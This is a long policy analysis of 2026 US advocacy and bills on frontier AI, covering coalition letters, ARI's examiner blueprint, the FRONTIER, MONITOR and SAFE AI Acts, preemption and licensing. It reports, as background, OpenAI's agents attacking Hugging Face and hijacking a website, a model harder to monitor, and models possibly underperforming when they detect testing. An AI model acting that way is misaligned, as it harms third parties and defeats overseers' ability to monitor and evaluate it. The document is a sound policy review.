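Some AI security experts had long expected politicians to act only after an accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", in reference to the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. The next day, in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) quoted Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, as saying that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and compulsory disclosure of security incidents.

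The attack had a large effect partly because officials were already nervous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubted that it would lead to regulation by itself. He thought it mattered as one of several shocks, coming only months after Claude Mythos Preview.

People also disagreed about the lesson of the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for models with fewer restrictions, because the leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack and the staff had used a Chinese open model instead. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the United States should support open models of its own, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict such models and then do more to defend companies. A federal safety standard was not the obvious response to the incident, so advocates had to argue for one.

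Their first request was cautious. On 31 July ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and dozens of other organizations signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). The letter called voluntary commitments insufficient, but mainly asked Congress to investigate and to examine whether stronger safeguards were needed. FedScoop reported some interest in such an investigation. Many of the signatories were progressive or environmental groups, including several that campaign against fossil fuels. Leicht had warned that such coalitions make AI safety look like one more left-wing cause.

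On 4 September, while the Senate was away, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. The company's newest model was also harder to monitor than earlier ones. Senators were due back on 14 September.

### The letter of 16 September

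Two days after the Senate returned, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to its Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. They asked that any federal framework let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and called this a "minimum requirement". They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to be free to go further than Congress. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

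The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The list was shorter than July's but more politically varied, with the conservative Institute for Family Studies signing alongside Common Cause and Consumer Reports. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, signed as an individual.

The 20 organizations that signed the September letter did not mention CAISI, NIST or funding in it. Only five of them had signed the April letter: ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, the research group FAR.AI and Public Knowledge. Most of the others had not asked for CAISI funding in April, so the September letter is not evidence that the organizations changed their priorities from funding an office to demanding rules.

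The two letters also went to different people. The appropriators who received the first decide how much agencies can spend, so asking them for licensing or audits would have been pointless. The Senate leaders who received the second were supposed to be working on a framework for AI governance. A group might therefore have written both letters without changing its priorities.

### What pushed the groups towards rules

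The letters differ largely because they had different recipients, but that doesn't explain why ARI and its allies set a minimum at all. The groups' own explanation is that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Their explanation is credible, since the groups that signed both letters went from asking for an investigation on 31 July to specifying what a law must contain on 16 September.

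ARI's May poll and June advertisements show that the incidents strengthened a position it already held. The incidents also changed what seemed possible in Congress. On 15 September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a law could leave each company to propose its own steps and defend them afterwards. The next day's letter insisted that the government write the standards, so it may have been a response to this proposal as much as to the attacks.

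Public opinion had favoured regulation for longer. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, 77 percent of registered voters thought federal action was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). This support made it safer to ask for binding rules, but it doesn't explain why the groups waited until September. Nor does it show that the public preferred rules to institutions. A July survey of voters in political battlegrounds found large majorities for both a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test (Washington Examiner, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*).

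Disappointment with CAISI after its months of upheaval is another plausible reason, but the documents support this only indirectly. None of the groups wrote that they had lost faith in the office, though they did object to how the executive branch was using its discretion. In August ARI complained that the administration was regularly blocking model releases "based on unspecified criteria". Senators were making the same complaint. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Mark Warner's office, describes how he and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards. This worry is a reason to want rules in statute, because a statute limits officials as well as companies.

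When the letter arrived, Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections, as Everett and Gold reported the same day. Some signatories kept pressing. *Tell Congress*, a petition from Design It For Us, a youth group that had signed the letter, demanded action before 2027 and added that regulators should be able to block dangerous models. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily with them. The groups couldn't have known this in September, but it means their letter may influence the next Congress more than the one that received it.

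### ARI's blueprint kept the office

A plan that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August, between its two letters, is the best evidence on whether it had given up on capacity. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal standards and a permanent body of government examiners. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and that spend at least $100 million a year on training.

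Each developer would publish a safety framework, as the state laws already require, but a federal regulator would decide what an adequate framework contains. The framework would have to deal with five subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- AI systems that automate AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control

The regulator would update its standards on a fixed schedule, using technical analysis from CAISI, and could never lower the level of safety they require.

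Government examiners would then check two things: whether the company follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. Some would work like the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. Private auditors could take over part of the first job once enough competent ones existed, in three phases:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. The government and a private auditor chosen by the developer both examine the developer on each subject.
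3. Two private auditors do most of the work. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Even in the last phase, the government would do some of the examinations on every subject so that its staff kept their skills. It would never delegate decisions about what is good enough, because they also shape the next set of standards. ARI describes this capacity as "permanent" and wants Congress to give the examiners dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

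The plan also includes emergency orders to stop a dangerous activity. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would end after nine years if Congress didn't renew it.

ARI therefore added rules to its earlier request for capacity. Its examiners would need far more expertise than CAISI would under the April letter, since they would have to visit companies and judge their precautions as well as test models. The blueprint is vaguer about cost, giving neither a budget nor a number of staff. That omission matters, given how Congress has treated CAISI's modest requests. The other September signatories are harder to judge, because a group can sign a demand for standards without lobbying to fund the staff who would write them.

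The table collects the main public requests. "Both" means that a proposal contained a government office as well as duties for developers.

| Group | Date | Main ask | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | April 2023 | Audits, computing controls, liability and national agencies | Both |
| Center for AI Policy | April 2024 | Permits from a new federal regulator | Both |
| Sponsors of SB 1047 | 2024 | Safety duties for developers of large models | Mainly binding |
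| ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council | October 2024 | Codify the US AI Safety Institute | Capacity |
| ARI, Encode and others | 2025 | No federal freeze on state AI laws | Protects state rules |
| Encode and other sponsors of SB 53 | 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Transparency and reporting |
| ARI and 25 others | April 2026 | More money for NIST and CAISI | Capacity |
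| Institute for Progress | 2026 | An $84 million CAISI | Capacity |
| Public Citizen, ARI and others | July 2026 | A congressional investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Information |
| ARI | August 2026 | Federal standards and permanent examiners | Both |
| ARI and 19 others | September 2026 | Standards set by government, compulsory audits | Binding |
| PauseAI | Since 2023 | An international pause on the most powerful AI | Binding |

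### Groups that stayed with capacity

The Institute for Progress signed the April letter but not the September one. Its most detailed work on this subject is the estimate of what an effective CAISI would cost, and it hasn't joined the campaign for government-set standards. This fits its general purpose of speeding up scientific and technological progress, and it probably makes its advice on budgets more persuasive to Republicans. A missing signature is weak evidence, though, because organizations decline to sign letters for many reasons, including objections to a single sentence.

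Winter and Bullock's Institute for Law & AI was also absent in September. But its position is less exclusively focused on building capacity than radical optionality might suggest. In late July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of their earlier draft, with compulsory audits and narrower preemption. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He added that passing it still looked difficult.

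Leicht also thought this bill was worth pursuing, and he valued its outside evaluations as a fast way to build capacity and learn what was happening inside companies. Both men could support this binding requirement without abandoning their earlier arguments, because an audit produces information. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group more closely associated with strict rules, also called the revision a step in the right direction. By the summer of 2026 the two camps were closer on legislation than their essays suggest. The September letter goes further than Bullock's praise, demanding that the government decide what counts as safe enough.

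### Groups that wanted a halt throughout

Some groups have always wanted more than a testing office. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, spent two decades mainly on technical research. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and the institute then turned mainly to persuading governments and the public. ControlAI, which began in Britain, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had endorsed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

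These groups also want institutions. PauseAI's proposed treaty would set up an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and MIRI's researchers have drafted an agreement that depends on inspectors who can monitor stocks of AI chips. But these groups want governments to decide on a ban first and then build the considerable capacity it would need.

Campaigners for a halt have also become less isolated. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, Ted Lieu's office lists both ControlAI and ARI as supporters of a July 2026 bill. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, so the position now has sponsors in Congress, although Irwin found most lawmakers occupied with other things. When December's three federal bills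 left stronger state laws in place, Hashim and colleagues called it a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Campaigners for a halt may have contributed to that shift by making standards and audits look moderate. The incidents could have had the same effect without them, and no evidence in the record distinguishes the two explanations.

### Placing experts in government

Advocates and their donors have also tried to build government capacity without asking Congress to act. Fellowship programmes recruit people with technical knowledge, pay their salaries and place them in congressional offices or federal agencies for a year or two. TechCongress has done this for technology policy in general since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, focuses on AI and other emerging technologies. A host office gets an expert it could rarely afford to hire, and some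 fellows stay in government when their fellowship ends.

Funding fellows appeals to donors because it doesn't depend on a floor vote or an annual appropriation, and a fellow who drafts a bill may accomplish more than an outsider who gets half an hour with an aide. Fellowships are less useful to a testing office, which needs dozens of permanent engineers.

The main criticism concerns funding. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon's fellows, some of whom worked for the congressional committees and agencies that were considering AI rules. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics thought the fellows would focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms such as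 discrimination, and steer them towards licensing rules that large companies could meet more easily than small ones.

A fellow works for the member or agency that hosts them, and an office can ignore advice it doesn't like. But voters can't easily see who pays an aide's salary, and a donor can gain influence without giving instructions by paying for people who already share its concerns. The same objection applies to programmes unconnected to AI safety groups. Two months after its first report, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellowships in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

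## Can one bill deliver both?

If one bill created an office and also imposed duties on developers, advocates would not have to choose between them. The first detailed attempt in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. Some of its 45 sections covered subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as school curricula and labour statistics. The sections on frontier AI would have made CAISI a regulator, required developers to undergo audits, and overridden many state laws in return.

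### What the June draft offered

The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it its own statute. It authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 through 2029. Roll Call reported that this was in addition to any fees from licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private auditors that would judge developers' precautions.

The draft would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took much of this language almost word for word from California's SB 53, but it also would have let federal officials write detailed rules, which Bullock considers its main advantage over the state laws. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a "minimum quality" for such documents.

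Rules matter even more for audits. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. The June draft would have had CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum audit requirements, and revoke bad auditors' licences. The office and the duties would therefore have strengthened each other.

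The draft still left a gap in enforcement. CAISI could have penalized a developer that hired no auditor or withheld its records, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen to one that let the auditor in but ignored the findings. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points to one remedy. If an IVO found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. That would help in an extreme case, but not when an auditor found sloppy precautions in a model that posed no obvious immediate danger.

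### Bullock's case against the trade

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock concluded that this made the whole package harmful as written, though he thought its federal provisions were the best yet proposed.

His argument begins with the draft's definition of development, which covered training, fine-tuning and a company's decision before release that a model is safe enough. No earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows exactly how courts would read it. But courts have usually looked at what a state law does, not just its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A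 court might similarly strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as a Colorado law and some California privacy rules. He also thought this was bad politics, because child safety laws have powerful supporters and the draft offered them nothing in return.

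The larger loss would have been laws that states hadn't written yet. Bullock expected AI's risks to become harder to deny between 2027 and 2029, and states to pass stricter laws as a result. If Congress blocked those laws and then failed to update its own, the country could be stuck with rules from 2026.

Some commentators replied that the clause applied only to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought courts would probably reject that reading, but agreed that a swap limited to those three laws would be a very reasonable compromise. He thought an amendment limiting the clause to those laws would have led most AI safety advocates to support the draft or at least stop opposing it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends even the original clause as measured, because states could still have regulated how people use AI.

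Defenders of the bill could also point to its time limit, since states would have recovered their powers after three years. That is a real concession, but three years is a long time in AI, and developers would have had a strong reason to lobby for an extension. Courts could also have applied the preemption clause as soon as it took effect, while CAISI would have needed an appropriation, new staff and finished rules before its first useful audit. Congress could avoid this gap by suspending state laws only once the federal rules that replace them are in force.

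Bullock wanted advocates to do more than reject the draft. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June relied on a power not designed for AI and gave the company no hearing, and he expected more decisions like that if Congress did nothing. He also thought it might be worthwhile to enact the basic legal framework for a regulator even under a commerce secretary with little interest in AI safety, because the legal powers would already exist when the politics changed.

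The draft pleased few people in either party. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to King. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but told reporters, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

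### The July bill dropped CAISI's money

Obernolte and Trahan responded quickly. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill that kept the core of the draft. Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill sorted developers into three tiers, which Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines by training computation, revenue and spending:

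- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it had.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending would also retain an IVO to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

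The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, would have closed the gap that let OpenAI avoid telling California about the attack on Hugging Face. It lists "loss of control of such model" as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack.

The commerce secretary could also have suspended the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing at which the secretary would have had to justify the order. No other federal official could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds. This would have prevented a repeat of the Fable decision, but it would also have left the government with fewer ways to act if the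 secretary refused to.

King thinks the bill's main strength is that it writes no technical standards into law. IVOs would decide which tests and precautions matter, and could revise those decisions as models changed. The bill would create a market that specialists from AI companies and the insurance industry could enter, and developers would avoid an IVO with a reputation for slow, expensive or incompetent work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, made a similar case in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases.

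However, Bullock worries about Illinois because developers dislike slow and expensive auditors. A thorough assessment takes longer and costs more than a superficial one. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to deter superficial assessments, but it works only if the Commerce Department employs people who can recognise them. The bill also required Congress's audit office to report each year on whether IVOs were staying independent of the industry, which would at least have exposed a loss of independence.

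The July bill was weaker on that point than the June draft. It would have given the regulatory work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and the sponsors' summary lists no money for that official and no role for CAISI. King wants Congress to fund CAISI's research heavily but prefers to keep CAISI out of regulation. That separation is defensible, since companies may be more open with scientists who can't penalize them. But the regulatory duties were now in one bill and CAISI's money was in another, H.R. 9363, which would authorize a fifth as much.

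The under secretary would also have been easy to sideline. According to the summary, the commerce secretary would have made the appointment, apparently without a Senate vote. A secretary who disliked the programme could have chosen someone who disliked it too.

King found two further loopholes. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and stay out of the top tier because it had no revenue. Officials could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing might escape the law altogether. SB 1047's threshold had a similar weakness. Lawmakers could fix both of King's loopholes in a few words.

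The new bill narrowed the preemption clause to audits, incident reports, and transparency about catastrophic risk. This was close to the narrow swap Bullock had said he could accept, and he praised the bill highly. King reads the clause as blocking only new state laws, while Trahan's office says it was aimed at statutes like those already passed in California, New York and Illinois. A court would have had to decide whether those laws survived.

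### Drafts from the Senate and from Anthropic

Preemption returned in September, when Senate negotiators were considering a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing AI agents, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another framework for catastrophic risk, from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

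In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it put the company's business interests first. Many AI safety advocates also criticized the draft. Anthropic has long justified competing at the frontier partly by saying that a leading company can win better AI policy in Washington, so Hashim treats the draft as a test of that claim.

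One of Hashim's two charges is that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. A good law might also do this to some extent, because the government currently improvises with powers such as export controls, and any statute that gives companies a hearing and a deadline narrows what officials can do. The FRONTIER Act's rule against other kinds of restriction would have had that effect. Anthropic, whose models went offline in June, had an obvious interest in such protections for companies, but Bullock, who doesn't work for an AI company, also wanted them. Whether the narrowing is acceptable depends on how strong the replacement power is, and Hashim found Anthropic's draft too weak.

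The other objection is that a weak law passed now could prevent a strong one later. This is far from certain, since American lawmakers have so far kept asking for more after passing modest state laws. But Congress would find it unusually easy to treat a federal law supported by a leading AI company as settling the issue, especially during a brief period when stricter bills have a chance.

### The three bills of December

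By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which no longer had Obernolte's name on it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, two weeks after publishing an outline.

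The table compares the three with the two earlier versions. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues don't cover in their comparison of the December bills.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | CAISI, outside NIST | New under secretary of commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI |
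| Information powers | Frameworks, incident reports, IVO audits | The same, plus a public registry of developers | IVO evaluations | IVO evaluations | Government evaluators inside companies, incident reports |
| Hiring and money | $100 million a year for three years, plus licence fees | None in the sponsors' summary | — | — | — |
| Binding standards | Minimum quality for frameworks | Minimum requirements for frameworks | No federal safety standards | Government approval for each advanced model | Government-set safety standards |
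| Power to block | A court, at an attorney general's request | Emergency orders of up to 45 or 90 days | Yes | No release without approval | Yes, plus emergency orders |
| Start date | Audits would wait for CAISI's rules | Main rules due within 180 days | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |

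The MONITOR Act revives a 2023 proposal by Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley. Their framework would have made developers of sophisticated models register with an independent oversight body and test their models before release to keep a licence. Schiff's bill would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing instead. The 2023 body would have been more independent of the president, at least until June, when the Supreme Court weakened independent commissioners' protection against being fired. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites the loss of control of AI agents that summer and Congress's failure to regulate social media as reasons for the bill. Schiff was especially interested in placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and wanted a law so that this would not depend on each company's agreement.

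The SAFE AI Act would build the most capacity and impose the strictest rules of the three bills. Government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government-written standards, and developers would be liable when a model took an unintended action against a third party, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. The bill satisfies every minimum demand in the September coalition's letter, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the government-set standards that mattered most to the signatories.

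It is also the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. CAISI could limit the growth of a developer's model capabilities, or the resources the developer puts into building models, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. By contrast, another 2026 bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would add only capacity: officials could learn that a dangerous change was under way but would have no new means of stopping it. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill would direct CAISI to track AI systems that carry out AI research. The office describes it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for slowing such research.

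Enforcing the two kinds of limit would take different skills. Inspectors can count computing chips, so a limit on resources is fairly practical. A limit on capabilities needs a test that measures them reliably, and a model may score below its true ability if it detects that it is being tested. The power is also optional, so a president who opposed slowing AI down could make sure that CAISI never used it.

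### Rules that need more staff than they provide

Stricter bills need more people to implement them, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned about compulsory testing before release.

If the SAFE AI Act placed 12 evaluators in each of the five leading developers, those 60 people would cost roughly $27 million a year, based on the cost per employee estimated earlier. That is as much as the president requested for all of CAISI. CAISI's existing appropriation of $10 million would pay for about four evaluators at each company, with nobody left to write standards.

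A licensing office could manage with fewer people if IVOs did the testing, but it would still have to review their conclusions. Suppose five developers each applied for approval of six models a year, and a government team took six weeks to review each application. A team could then finish eight or nine a year, so 30 applications would require four teams. With two teams, the office would finish about 17 and leave 13 waiting, and the backlog would grow every year. Developers would complain that the government was holding back American AI, and officials would be tempted to approve models they hadn't properly examined. These figures are invented, but advocates should want to see real ones before they support a licensing bill.

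Proposals to deliver both in one bill usually rely on private verification. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo supporting compulsory vetting, treats CAISI and IVOs as two of the strongest ways to do it. Private firms can pay the salaries technical experts expect and hire without waiting for Congress. The Washington Examiner opinion article adds that funding CAISI would not be enough because the necessary tests don't exist yet.

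That last reason applies to private firms too, since they would also have to invent the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with only about five frontier developers, the government might work faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. This is persuasive while so few companies are at the frontier, but if 30 companies reached it, private firms could probably expand more easily than a federal office.

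Liability needs much less staff, because injured people and their lawyers bring the cases. The institute considers liability the part that would give the other duties consequences, if lawmakers turn the general principle into a standard courts can use. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it can't replace a test before release.

### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues consider the delay before the SAFE AI Act takes effect its biggest problem. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law in less than six months. If the new Congress began work on it in January 2027 and passed it in July, most of the law would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. The administration responsible for enforcing it might have had no part in writing it, and could begin by postponing the start date.

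The delay gives the agency time to prepare, though. Green-Lowe's schedule for a similar law allowed about 20 months. If the duties started earlier, they could take effect before anyone was ready to enforce them, the problem that led the European Commission to propose postponing its rules for high-risk AI. If CAISI already had a few hundred experts and tested standards, Congress could shorten the wait considerably. This is probably the strongest practical argument in the late-2026 debate for having built capacity first.

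Congress could also stagger the duties. Incident reports need little preparation, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials only 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The same law could let CAISI start hiring immediately and delay the safety standards.

The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act have the opposite problem, because they would be available almost at once. For the first year and a half, the commerce secretary could halt a model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to help decide which one. The secretary would rely on voluntary tests, intelligence agencies and whatever the developer disclosed. That is better than having no power to act, but it is similar to the situation in June, when the government blocked Fable.

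### Objections to licensing and the problem of open weights

Critics of licensing doubt that officials should decide which models the public can use. Licensing gives large companies with compliance departments an advantage over new competitors, and companies that already hold licences have a reason to support expensive requirements. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing AI models would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build them.

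High thresholds partly address this. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with little revenue would have had to publish a report on each frontier model and report incidents, and most AI companies would have had no duties. But a requirement to get a licence before release applies to every model above the threshold, and a threshold based on computing power covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, unless officials raise it.

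The danger of political abuse is harder to address. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute could make those decisions more predictable and give companies a way to appeal. But it would also give every future administration the power to withhold approval from a company it disliked, and the government's dispute with Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. Safety advocates who support a licence therefore have strong reason to want published criteria, deadlines and court review.

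Defenders of open-weight models have a more specific complaint. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and change it. Researchers can examine it without permission, and small companies can build on it without depending on a rival. Hugging Face's staff had to use a Chinese open model to analyse the attack on their company. If licences were hard to get for open models, more Americans might have to rely on Chinese ones.

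Liability could be a bigger problem. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off customers who misuse it, but the developer of an open model can do neither. If the SAFE AI Act made developers responsible for everything a model did after someone else removed its safeguards, few American companies would release a powerful open model. The final text would need to define how far a developer's responsibility extends after someone else modifies the model.

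Open models are useful because people can copy them freely, but that also makes them the clearest case for a check before release. An emergency order can take a company's own service offline, as happened with Fable, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If an open model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials could effectively prevent its spread only before release. A sensible licence might therefore set stricter requirements for open releases, but only for models with dangerous abilities that people can't already get elsewhere.

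Foreign models limit what any of these bills could achieve. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 without needing permission from the US Commerce Department, and American users could download an open Chinese model even if Congress licensed every American one. Strict American rules might push users towards less safe products. This objection is strong when foreign models are nearly as capable as American ones. It is weaker against rules for the best models, where American companies are still some months ahead, and it doesn't apply to accidents inside an American company's test environment.

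### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The June draft never became a bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, identified as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), went to two House committees. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act about a month before the end of this Congress, when every unfinished bill lapses, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. The text of the SAFE AI Act is still open to changes. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice and working with the relevant committees (Office of Rep. Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

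The new Democratic majorities will make hearings and committee votes easier to get, but they won't be enough to pass a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto any that pass. Sponsors therefore need Republican support. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July. The revised bill had none in December, although Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act had one, Maloy, who emphasized that it would leave Utah free to set its own safeguards.

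Preemption probably explains part of this change. Obernolte had wanted for months to override state AI laws, and he accepted audits and a well-funded CAISI to get a Democrat to agree. The December bills keep most of what Trahan gained from that bargain but drop preemption. Public alarm may now be strong enough to win Republican votes without it, and Maloy's support suggests that some Republicans value state authority more than a single national rule. If alarm isn't enough, negotiators are likely to offer preemption again in 2027. Advocates will then have to decide which state laws they would give up for a federal regulator, and how much money and staff it would need before they agreed.
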